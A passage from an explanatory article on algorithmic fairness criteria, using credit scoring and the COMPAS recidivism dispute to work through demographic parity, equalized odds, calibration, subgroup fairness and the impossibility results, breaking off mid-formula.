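# Fairness criteria for algorithms and what they miss when models are judged against historical data

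## How a predictive system is built and tested

Fairness criteria are formal tests of whether a predictive system treats groups or individuals fairly. A predictive system is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates something unknown about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, to inform a decision. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists lending, hiring and online advertising as fields where such systems are already common, and pretrial detention, child welfare and public health as fields where they are spreading. Most fairness criteria compare a model's predictions with recorded past outcomes, so the result depends on the quality of the record as well as on the model.

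Lending makes a good first example because it is old, and because US regulators have described in detail how lenders go about it.

### From past records to a loan

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how a model builder compares a sample of borrowers at two dates, usually 18 to 24 months apart. The first date supplies the features, which are facts about each borrower that the model may use, such as past late payments, the share of available credit in use, and the age of the accounts. The period between the dates supplies the label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Lenders call an account in good standing a "good" and a default a "bad". Most people pay their debts, so it is hard to find enough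 bads. An old rule of thumb is to use at least 1,500.

Credit records can yield hundreds of candidate features. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen. The builder then fits a formula, usually a logistic regression, that ties the features to the label:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability that the borrower repays, the x's are the features, and the b's are weights the builder chooses to fit the past accounts as closely as possible. The builder then rescales the result to get the score. The FICO score, for example, runs from 300 to 850.

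To turn a score into a decision, the lender also needs a threshold, the score at or above which it will lend. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), part of a manual for US bank examiners, calls this the cut-off score and says banks set it by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank six times what a good loan earns, a ratio the textbook chapter *Classification* uses for illustration. Lending to someone with repayment probability p then brings an expected gain of p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. A bank with different costs would set a different threshold, so one bank could approve an applicant whom another would refuse with the same score.

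### Testing on held-out records

Before using the model, the builder tests it on a hold-out sample, a set of past borrowers whose records were not used to fit the formula. The model scores them as if they were new applicants, and the builder compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes.

Suppose the hold-out sample has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 800 repaid. The share of a group that has the outcome in question is its base rate, in this case 80%. Crossing the predictions with the recorded outcomes gives a table with four cells (the numbers are invented):

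| | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as not repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay | 640 true positives | 60 false positives | 700 |
| Predicted not to repay | 160 false negatives | 140 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model predicts to have it, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model predicts not to have it, here 160 of 800, or 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines the false positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which here would be 60 of the 700 people predicted to repay, or about 9%.

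Counting correct predictions is not enough to judge this model, because the two kinds of error have different costs. The model gets 780 of 1,000 predictions right, while a model that predicted repayment for everybody would get 800 right. But a default loses the bank six times what a repaid loan earns, so the second model would earn 800 units and lose 1,200, while the first earns 640 and loses 360. The errors also affect different people, since a false negative is an applicant who would have repaid but gets no loan.

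"Positive" means that a person has the outcome, whether or not it is welcome. A false positive in lending gets a loan, but in a bail decision, where the outcome is usually re-arrest, a false positive may be jailed for a crime they would not have committed.

A fairness test also requires each person's protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The tester fills in the four-cell table separately for each group and compares the results, which are less reliable for small groups. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve data from 2003 on 174,047 people with both a score and a recorded outcome. Of these, 133,165 were white and 7,906 were Asian, so the error rates for the Asian group are based on about a seventeenth as many people as those for the white group.

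### Target, label and decision

People who discuss these systems use the word "outcome" for three separate things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The target is what the user wants the system to predict or find. For a bank, this is creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. The label is the recorded outcome that stands in for the target in the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples: loan default stands in for creditworthiness, the cost of care for medical need, and a supervisor's review for job performance. The decision is what somebody then does, such as granting or refusing the loan. Authors use these terms differently. In *Classification*, "target" means the recorded outcome, and "label" often means the model's own prediction.

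Someone has to choose the label, and the right choice is rarely obvious. In the Federal Reserve data, a person is labelled bad after falling 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new collection account. A borrower who paid every instalment on a car loan but fell 90 days behind on a store card is therefore labelled bad. According to the FDIC, banks define good and bad differently, and a bank's definition for scoring need not match the one in its loss accounts.

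The decision also affects the label, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, in which the modeller makes assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved and sorts them into goods and bads accordingly, so their recorded outcomes are educated guesses. The FDIC describes a normal development sample as at least 1,000 goods, 1,000 bads and about 750 rejected applicants.

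Decisions can also cause the label to diverge from the target. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of treatment programmes, where enrolling can raise a patient's medical costs while improving their health. If cost is used to measure need, the patient will seem to have got worse.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that unfairness arises from the rule that turns a prediction into an action, and that nobody can judge a prediction algorithm fair or unfair without assuming some such rule. That seems right for the bank, which could respond to a score that predicts trouble by refusing the loan or by offering a smaller one on easier terms, and these treat the applicant very differently. The quality of the estimate still matters, because a lender with a misleading estimate cannot reliably apply even a well-meant rule to the right people.

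### Why most fairness tests use only the label

The bank's files do not contain the target, so a tester has only the features, the group, the prediction and the label. *Classification* calls a criterion "observational" if the statistical pattern of such recorded quantities fully determines whether the criterion is met. With two groups, a yes-or-no prediction and a yes-or-no label, that pattern consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of group, prediction and label. These numbers are enough to check the standard group criteria.

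Two banks can have the same eight numbers even if their staff record late payments differently. Suppose staff at the first bank log every late payment, while staff at the second overlook late payments by customers from one group and log them strictly for customers from the other. The second bank's label then departs from its target in a way that differs between groups, which researchers call label bias. Every observational test gives the two banks the same result, because these tests use only the eight numbers and not how they were produced.

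Testing a model on a hold-out sample does not reveal whether it has learned the second bank's habits, because the sample and the rest of the data come from the same files, which the same staff kept. A model that has learned those habits will do well on held-out records that reflect them.

Demographic parity, a common criterion, requires only that each group receive the decision at the same rate, so it can be tested without labels. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, count this as an advantage where reliable labels are missing. But the criterion does not measure whether loans went to people who could repay them.

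### Leaving out the protected attribute

An obvious first step toward fairness is to withhold race or sex from the model. In the standard definition, which Gajane and Pechenizkiy give, a predictor satisfies "fairness through unawareness" if the prediction process makes no explicit use of protected attributes. US lenders have worked under a similar rule for decades. The Federal Reserve lists race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and marital status as information that a credit-scoring system may not use.

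The rule has limited effect because other features carry the same information as the protected attribute. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature is a weak predictor of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds. Suppose that two groups are equally large, and that each feature follows a bell curve whose average differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the features are independent, the best possible guess at group membership from n features is right with probability Φ(0.1 × √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 54% for one feature, 84% for a hundred and about 98% for four hundred. Real features overlap, so accuracy still rises as features are added, but more slowly. If a model used the protected attribute and the builder then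 removes it, retraining can recover nearly the same model from these "redundant encodings".

Removing race from the data can also cause problems. Some medication decisions legitimately depend on race because it correlates with an underlying cause, and making them independent of race can harm the patient. A lender with no record of its applicants' race cannot fill in the table for each group, so it cannot run the test. Credit records in the United States do not contain race, and the 2003 data include it only because the Social Security Administration supplied it.

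How far lenders must look beyond their inputs is now in legal dispute in the United States. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to include an "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test, effective July 21, 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October over the changes. Without an effects test, a lender that has dropped race from its inputs has much less legal reason to check whether the remaining features stand in for race.

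### Fifty years of fairness definitions

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces research on fairness criteria to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which educational and employment tests came under scrutiny. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as unequal chances of getting a job for people with equal chances of succeeding at it. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased against a group if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for that group's members. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias. In 1973 Robert Linn introduced, without endorsing it, what researchers now call predictive parity, which requires that among people predicted to succeed, the same share in each group does. By 1976 Petersen and Novick had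 written down equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. These definitions conflicted, there was no agreed way to choose among them, and the work nearly stopped. Machine-learning researchers took the subject up again from about 2011, mostly without using the earlier literature. Their work grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that does not use race as an input, of unfairness to Black defendants.

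Robert Thorndike had already objected in 1971 that the discussion of test fairness so far had treated the available outcome measure as "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". Larger studies after Cleary's found that the SAT predicted higher college grades for Black students than they went on to receive. Taken at face value, this means the test favoured them. Hutchinson and Mitchell mention another possibility, that the SAT is biased and the grades are more so.

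### Two questions about the record

Thorndike's objection concerns false records. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues note that measures of past repayment may count only loans from formal institutions, although immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending. The data then omit informal loans that their members repaid. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between the data and the world statistical bias. It raises the question of what a fairness test measures when the record is false.

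Even if every entry in the historical record is correct, the record may reflect unjust conditions, and it is then unclear what a fairness test based on it shows. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem societal bias and doubt that it always has a technical remedy. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that if women have worse chances of finding new work than men, a model should predict those worse chances accurately, and whoever distributes help to jobseekers should correct for the injustice. This works only if the person making the decision wants to make the correction, which the paper acknowledges with the word "hopefully".

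## Group criteria: equal selection, equal error rates, equal meaning of a score

Researchers have proposed dozens of group criteria. *Classification* sorts them into three families: independence, which requires equal selection rates; separation, which requires equal error rates; and sufficiency, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. One set of invented numbers is enough to show how they differ.

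A lender tests a tool on the records of 2,000 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. The tool flags borrowers it predicts will default, and the lender would refuse future applicants who are flagged. In group A, 500 people defaulted, and the tool flags 500 people, 400 of whom defaulted. In group B, 200 people defaulted, and the tool flags 200 people, 160 of whom defaulted.

| | Group A | Group B |
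|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, repaid | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This tool predicts default, so a false positive is a borrower who is flagged but repays. In the formulas below, G is the group, Y is the label (1 for default, 0 for repayment), Ŷ is the prediction (1 for a flag), and P(X | Z) is the share of people with X among those with Z.

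### What each rate divides by

Most of the disagreements between the criteria come down to the denominator.

| Rate | Divides by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | everyone | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate | people who repaid | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | people who defaulted | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| Precision | people with a flag | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
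| Default rate among the unflagged | people without a flag | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition divides the false positives by the number of people flagged. This gives the correct rate of 20% in group A, where 500 people were flagged and 500 repaid, but in group B it gives 20% instead of 5%. An auditor who made this mistake would miss a fourfold difference between the groups. Good textbooks also mix up error rates. The credit example in *Classification* describes the false positive rate as the rate of negative predictions among people who performed well, which is the false negative rate.

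### Equal selection rates

Independence means that the prediction is statistically independent of the group. For a yes-or-no decision this is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender's tool fails equal selection because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. In practice, testers allow some difference, setting either a maximum gap between the rates or a minimum ratio, such as the 80% rule in US discussions of disparate impact. The tool would clear 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.63, so it also fails the 80% rule.

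Demographic parity addresses the complaint that one group gets fewer loans than another. Anyone who can see who got a loan, such as a regulator or a neighbourhood association, can make this complaint. Many legal and professional frameworks use the criterion because it needs no labels, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026). Some of its defenders also hold that all groups have an equal claim to the good being lent or given, so a lender should share it out proportionally.

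*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives two standard objections to demographic parity, crediting them to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). One is that demographic parity rules out a perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A tool that flagged exactly the 500 people who defaulted in group A and the 200 who defaulted in group B would make no mistakes but still violate demographic parity.

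The other objection is that a lender can satisfy equal selection while treating one group carelessly. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from each group. In group B, it studies the files closely and picks 500 people who all repay. In group A, it picks at random, so about 250 of the 500 borrowers default and about 250 reliable applicants are denied loans. A few years later, the lender's records show that about half of group A's borrowers defaulted and none of group B's did, which could be used to justify lending less to group A.

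Dwork and colleagues call the deliberate version of this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They describe a milder variant in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm takes less care to invite the strongest ones. The same thing can happen by accident. A lender with few past borrowers from one group will have a poor model for that group and will choose badly among its applicants. *Classification* compares this with the "glass cliff", the finding that women and people of colour are more likely to become chief executive when a firm is already struggling.

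Conditional demographic parity is a more lenient version. It requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some respect W that the tester considers a legitimate reason for treating people differently:

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, G = B), for every value w

Suppose W is income. The tool flags 60% of people with low incomes and 10% of people with high incomes, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 800 people with low incomes and 200 with high incomes, and group B has the reverse. Then the tool flags 480 + 20 = 500 people in group A and 120 + 80 = 200 in group B, as in the table. It fails demographic parity by a wide margin but satisfies the conditional version.

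The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of W. If income is a fair reason to refuse a loan, the conditional result clears the lender. But the condition may also be the means of discrimination. *Classification* gives the example of an employer who demands more education than the job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. Comparing applicants with equal education would then hide the discrimination. Testers can also add conditions to any other group criterion, with the same risk.

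### Equal error rates

A reliable borrower in group A who is flagged can object that they would have repaid, and that this mistake happens more often to people in their group. Selection rates don't measure this difference. In the lender's data, one in five reliable borrowers in group A is flagged, compared with one in twenty in group B.

Separation addresses this complaint. It requires the prediction to be independent of the group among people with the same label. For yes-or-no predictions, Hardt and colleagues call it equalized odds:

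P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, the formula compares false positive rates. With y = 1, it compares the share of defaulters the tool catches in each group, which is equivalent to comparing false negative rates. The tool catches 80% of defaulters in both groups, but its false positive rates are 20% and 5%, so it fails the criterion.

Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that covers only people with the good outcome. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

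P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = B)

The tool clears 400 of 500 reliable borrowers in group A (80%) and 760 of 800 in group B (95%), so it fails here too. Hardt and colleagues write the criterion with 1 standing for the good outcome. Someone who applies their formula unchanged to a dataset where 1 means default will compare the shares of defaulters caught, find 80% in both groups, and wrongly report a pass.

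Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds always allows a perfect prediction. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds moves the burden of uncertainty from the applicants to the lender. If a lender knows little about one group, it still has to accept the same error rates for every group, which costs it money and gives it a reason to collect better data.

But the criterion only compares groups, so a worthless tool can pass it. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants from an older and a younger group. In both groups, it selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The error rates are equal across the groups, but the selection is no better than random.

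A lender can also pass by making things worse for the group that was better off. Hardt and colleagues show how to reach equalized odds without retraining a tool, by adjusting its predictions with different rules for each group and partly at random. In the borrower example, the tool separates good risks from bad ones less well in group A. Adjusting its predictions cannot bring that group's false positive rate down to 5% while still catching 80% of the defaulters, so the lender has to make the predictions for group B less accurate. One way is to flag a random 16% of the group B borrowers whom the tool had cleared, and clear a random 4% of those it had flagged. On average, it would still catch 160 of the group's 200 defaulters, but it would refuse 160 reliable borrowers instead of 40, and nobody in group A would gain a loan. Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates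 of 20%, so the lender would pass.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, lists it among the standard criticisms of group fairness. Hardt and colleagues have a partial answer, since a lender that turns away 120 good customers has a strong motive to improve its predictions for group A. That is persuasive where better data exist and the lender can afford them. Otherwise, the criterion leaves some people worse off and benefits no one. *Classification* suggests that in such cases it may be right to ask whether anyone should use machine learning for the decision at all.

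### Equal meaning of a score

A loan officer sees the tool's output before knowing who will repay, so the officer would naturally want a flag or score to mean the same thing for every applicant. An applicant might want this too, if people in her group with her score default less often than others with that score and she is charged for a risk she does not pose.

This is sufficiency. Once the officer knows the score S, learning the person's group adds nothing to the prediction:

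P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

For a tool that only flags or clears, this involves two comparisons, one among people with a flag and one among people without. Predictive parity is the comparison among people with a flag:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The lender's tool satisfies predictive parity because, in each group, 80% of the people it flags default. But it fails sufficiency, which also requires equal default rates among the people it clears. Of those people, 20% default in group A and 5% in group B.

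Calibration adds that the score must be the actual probability:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

If a score is calibrated in each group, 40% of the people with a score of 0.4 default in each group. Calibration adds only a minor requirement to sufficiency, that the score equal the default rate. If 40% of the people with a score of 7 default in both groups, the lender can rename the 7 as 0.4, and *Classification* proves that such renaming always turns a score that satisfies sufficiency into a calibrated one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, omits this requirement and calls a score well calibrated if each value corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

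Calibration and predictive parity are different criteria, although *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives them as two names for the same one. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity once a lender applies a threshold, for example by flagging everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. If 300 of the flagged people in one group have a score of 0.9 and 100 have 0.6, then 270 + 60 = 330 of the 400 default, or 82.5%. If 100 in another group have 0.9 and 300 have 0.6, then 90 + 180 = 270 of the 400 default, or 67.5%. Flagged people default at different rates in the two groups, even though people with the same score default at the same rate.

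These distinctions mattered in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica objected to its error rates. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that it satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers that it was calibrated. Chouldechova checked all three criteria on the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above on its ten-point scale. Its false positive and false negative rates differed between Black and white defendants across the range of cut-offs, so each side was right about its own criterion. Chouldechova also proved that, with recorded reoffending rates of 51% and 39% in the two groups, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

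A model can pass a calibration test without anyone trying to make it fair. If it predicts as well as its features allow, it is calibrated for every group that those features can identify. *Classification* illustrates this with an ordinary model that predicts income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. The model was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. Calibration generally fails when the features don't reveal who belongs to which group, so withholding race can harm it. When the features do reveal group membership, requiring calibration changes little.

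A lender can also discriminate on purpose while keeping its scores calibrated. Suppose it ignores what it knows about individuals and gives each person the average risk of their group, 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because half of the people scored 0.5 default and a fifth of the people scored 0.2 do. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.3, it refuses all of group A, including 500 people who would have repaid, and accepts all of group B, including 200 who will default. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes this kind of averaging and compares it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. This is possible because calibration does not require the lender to use the information it has.

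### Subgroups and individuals

All of these criteria compare averages, which can hide large differences within a group. Group A's flag rate would still be 50% if the tool flagged all of the men and none of the women, or the other way round.

A tool can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex and still treat combinations of the two very differently. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a population is split evenly between Black and white people and, independently, between men and women. The tool flags every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It satisfies both parity criteria because it flags half of each racial group and half of each sex, even though it flags all Black men and no Black women. Kearns and colleagues named this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party.

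Their remedy was to test a very large collection of subgroups at once, namely all those that a simple rule about protected attributes can describe. For demographic parity, they measure the unfairness to a subgroup as

(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its selection rate and the overall rate)

and require this product to stay below a chosen limit, γ, for every subgroup in the collection. For false positive rates they use the same product, but the share counts only members of the subgroup who do not have the outcome.

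With many attributes, nobody can check the subgroups one by one, so Kearns and colleagues turned the audit into a prediction problem. The auditor tries to predict the tool's flags from protected attributes alone, without income or credit history. If a simple rule predicts the flags better than guessing does, the people it picks out, or everyone else, have an unusual flag rate, and the auditor has found the unfairness. To audit false positives, the auditor does the same among people who repaid. Prediction problems of this kind can also be turned into audits, so auditing is as hard as solving them, and no fast method is guaranteed to do that in every case. In practice, ordinary learning methods often work well enough.

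They then trained models against such an auditor. In each round the auditor searches for the worst-treated subgroup, and the learner adds a penalty for treating it differently. The models had to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, using data with 18 protected attributes, mostly about racial make-up. Always predicting "low" would be wrong about 30% of the time. The trained models ranged from an error of about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no unfairness. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a false positive rate 10 points off the average in a subgroup whose low-crime communities are a quarter of the data. The results were measured on the training records, and the "individuals" are whole communities, so they show that the method can work but not much about how it would treat people. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness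 for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up on four datasets, found that models trained to be fair only on single attributes were substantially unfair to subgroups, and that fairness to subgroups could be greatly improved with little loss of accuracy.

Multiplying by the subgroup's size can hide large gaps in small subgroups. A subgroup with 2% of the population and a gap of 30 points gets 0.006, while one with 40% of the population and a gap of 2 points gets 0.008, so the second counts as worse. If γ is 0.007, the small subgroup passes despite its 30-point gap. Kearns and colleagues accepted this because rates in small groups are hard to estimate. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so the lender's 2,000 borrowers would average about two per combination.

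Later work mostly concerns this shortage of data. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed limit with a statistical test that reports unfairness only when a gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Using models trained on COMPAS records and on census incomes, they compared the test with a common rule of thumb that treats any gap of more than 10 points as unfair. The rule flagged some small subgroups whose gaps could well have been due to chance, and for one subgroup the result depended on how they split the data. It also failed to detect a small but real gap in a large group.

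A test of this kind has little power where groups are small, because there is little evidence about them. If 30% of the whole population gets a refusal, a subgroup of ten needs at least six refusals before the test finds discrimination. If 90% get a refusal, the test can't find discrimination against a subgroup of fewer than 35, even if everyone in it is refused. A lender with that refusal rate could therefore turn away all 30 applicants from a subgroup and the test would find nothing, but this would not show that the lender treated them fairly. Small groups also lose out under the weighting of Kearns and colleagues, though there the reason is their small share of the population.

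Training a model to be fair to small subgroups raises a similar difficulty, because the model may correct differences that are only noise. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) avoids this by enforcing fairness only for single attributes and for combinations with enough members. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) includes small groups but counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If the estimated gap is 12 points and the plausible range runs from 3 to 21, the gap counts as 3. If the range includes zero, the gap counts as zero, so a subgroup gets no protection until there is enough evidence of a gap. A training method based on this idea balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods when subgroups were sparse.

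The relevant subgroups may not be purely demographic, either. *CIFA* (2026), an auditing method for face-analysis systems, combines demographic groups with groups based on context to find disparities that neither kind of grouping reveals alone.

An auditor cannot keep adding subgroups indefinitely. As Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect tool is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. An auditor can identify those people only afterwards, and no tool that makes mistakes could treat them equally. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the audit to subgroups with simple descriptions. Some of the 100 reliable borrowers in group A who received a flag may belong to no subgroup that any audit would examine, and a passed group test gives them no assurance.

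## Why the group criteria conflict and which of them express fairness

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica article, begins with two arrests there. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter together worth $80. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

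Two cases do not establish a pattern, so the reporters followed 7,214 defendants for two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending. These are the results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score 5–10, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
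| Score 5–10, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score 1–4, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score 1–4, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score, and among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low one. ProPublica took this as evidence of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores predicted equally well in both groups. ProPublica's own table also largely supports that reply, since 63% of high-scoring Black defendants and 59% of high-scoring white defendants had a new arrest.

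The gap in error rates can lead to unequal time in jail. Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which a high score brings a harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added a year in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would on average spend about two and a half months longer in jail than white defendants who did not.

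*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in applying the cut-off date had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's sample. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The extra reoffenders raised the base rate and the precision, but they barely changed the error rates, because each error rate is calculated among either the reoffenders or the non-reoffenders alone. The correction therefore does not undermine ProPublica's complaint about error rates.

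### Why equal precision forces unequal error rates

The two sides could not both have been satisfied. Chouldechova showed this with an identity that ties together the numbers in any four-cell table. Let a group have N people and a base rate of p. Let TPR be the share of true cases the tool catches, which is one minus the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate, and PPV the precision. Then:

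true positives = TPR × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, so the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same ratio, so

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and therefore

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For both groups in the borrower table from the previous section, the tool has a precision of 80% and catches 80% of defaulters. Group A has a base rate of 50%, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. Group B has a base rate of 20%, so its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Both rates match the table.

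If two groups have the same precision and TPR, only p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome, can differ in the formula, so unequal base rates produce unequal false positive rates. Suppose COMPAS had been as precise for white defendants as for Black defendants and had caught the same share of reoffenders. White defendants, with their base rate of 39%, would still have had a false positive rate of about 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. Making the error rates equal would have made precision unequal. If white defendants had had the same error rates as Black defendants, only 51% of high-scoring white defendants would have had a new arrest, compared with 63% of high-scoring Black defendants.

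Tools that never flag anyone wrongly are an exception. A tool that flagged half of the defaulters in each group and nobody else would have a precision of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 50% in both groups, whatever the base rates. It would satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds. But it would fail sufficiency, which also requires the people it clears to default at the same rate in both groups. A third of those cleared in group A would default, compared with a ninth in group B.

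### The same conflict for scores

COMPAS produces scores, and the choice of 5 as the dividing line was ProPublica's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, removed the cut-off from the argument altogether. They considered scores between 0 and 1 and three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.
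- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The second and third conditions adapt equal error rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, p. For example, if 100 people in the group have a score of 0.4, their scores add up to 40, and calibration means that 40 of them have the outcome. These two totals also match at every other score, so the scores in the whole group add up to the number of people with the outcome. Dividing each total by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate.

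Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The first kind make up a share p of the group and the second kind a share 1 − p, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and both equations can hold only if y = 1, which makes x = 0. Since scores range from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must then score exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. Giving everybody the base rate as their score would then meet all three conditions, although it would be useless for telling people apart.

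Converting the lending tool's flags and clearances into calibrated scores shows the size of the effect. A flagged borrower gets a score of 0.8 in either group, while a cleared borrower gets 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. The average score among borrowers who repaid is then 0.32 in group A and about 0.09 in group B. Among borrowers who defaulted, it is 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. This is true however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks from experience faces the same limits as software.

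### Equal selection rates conflict with both

Demographic parity joins the conflict in the same way. A tool's flag rate in a group is

flag rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

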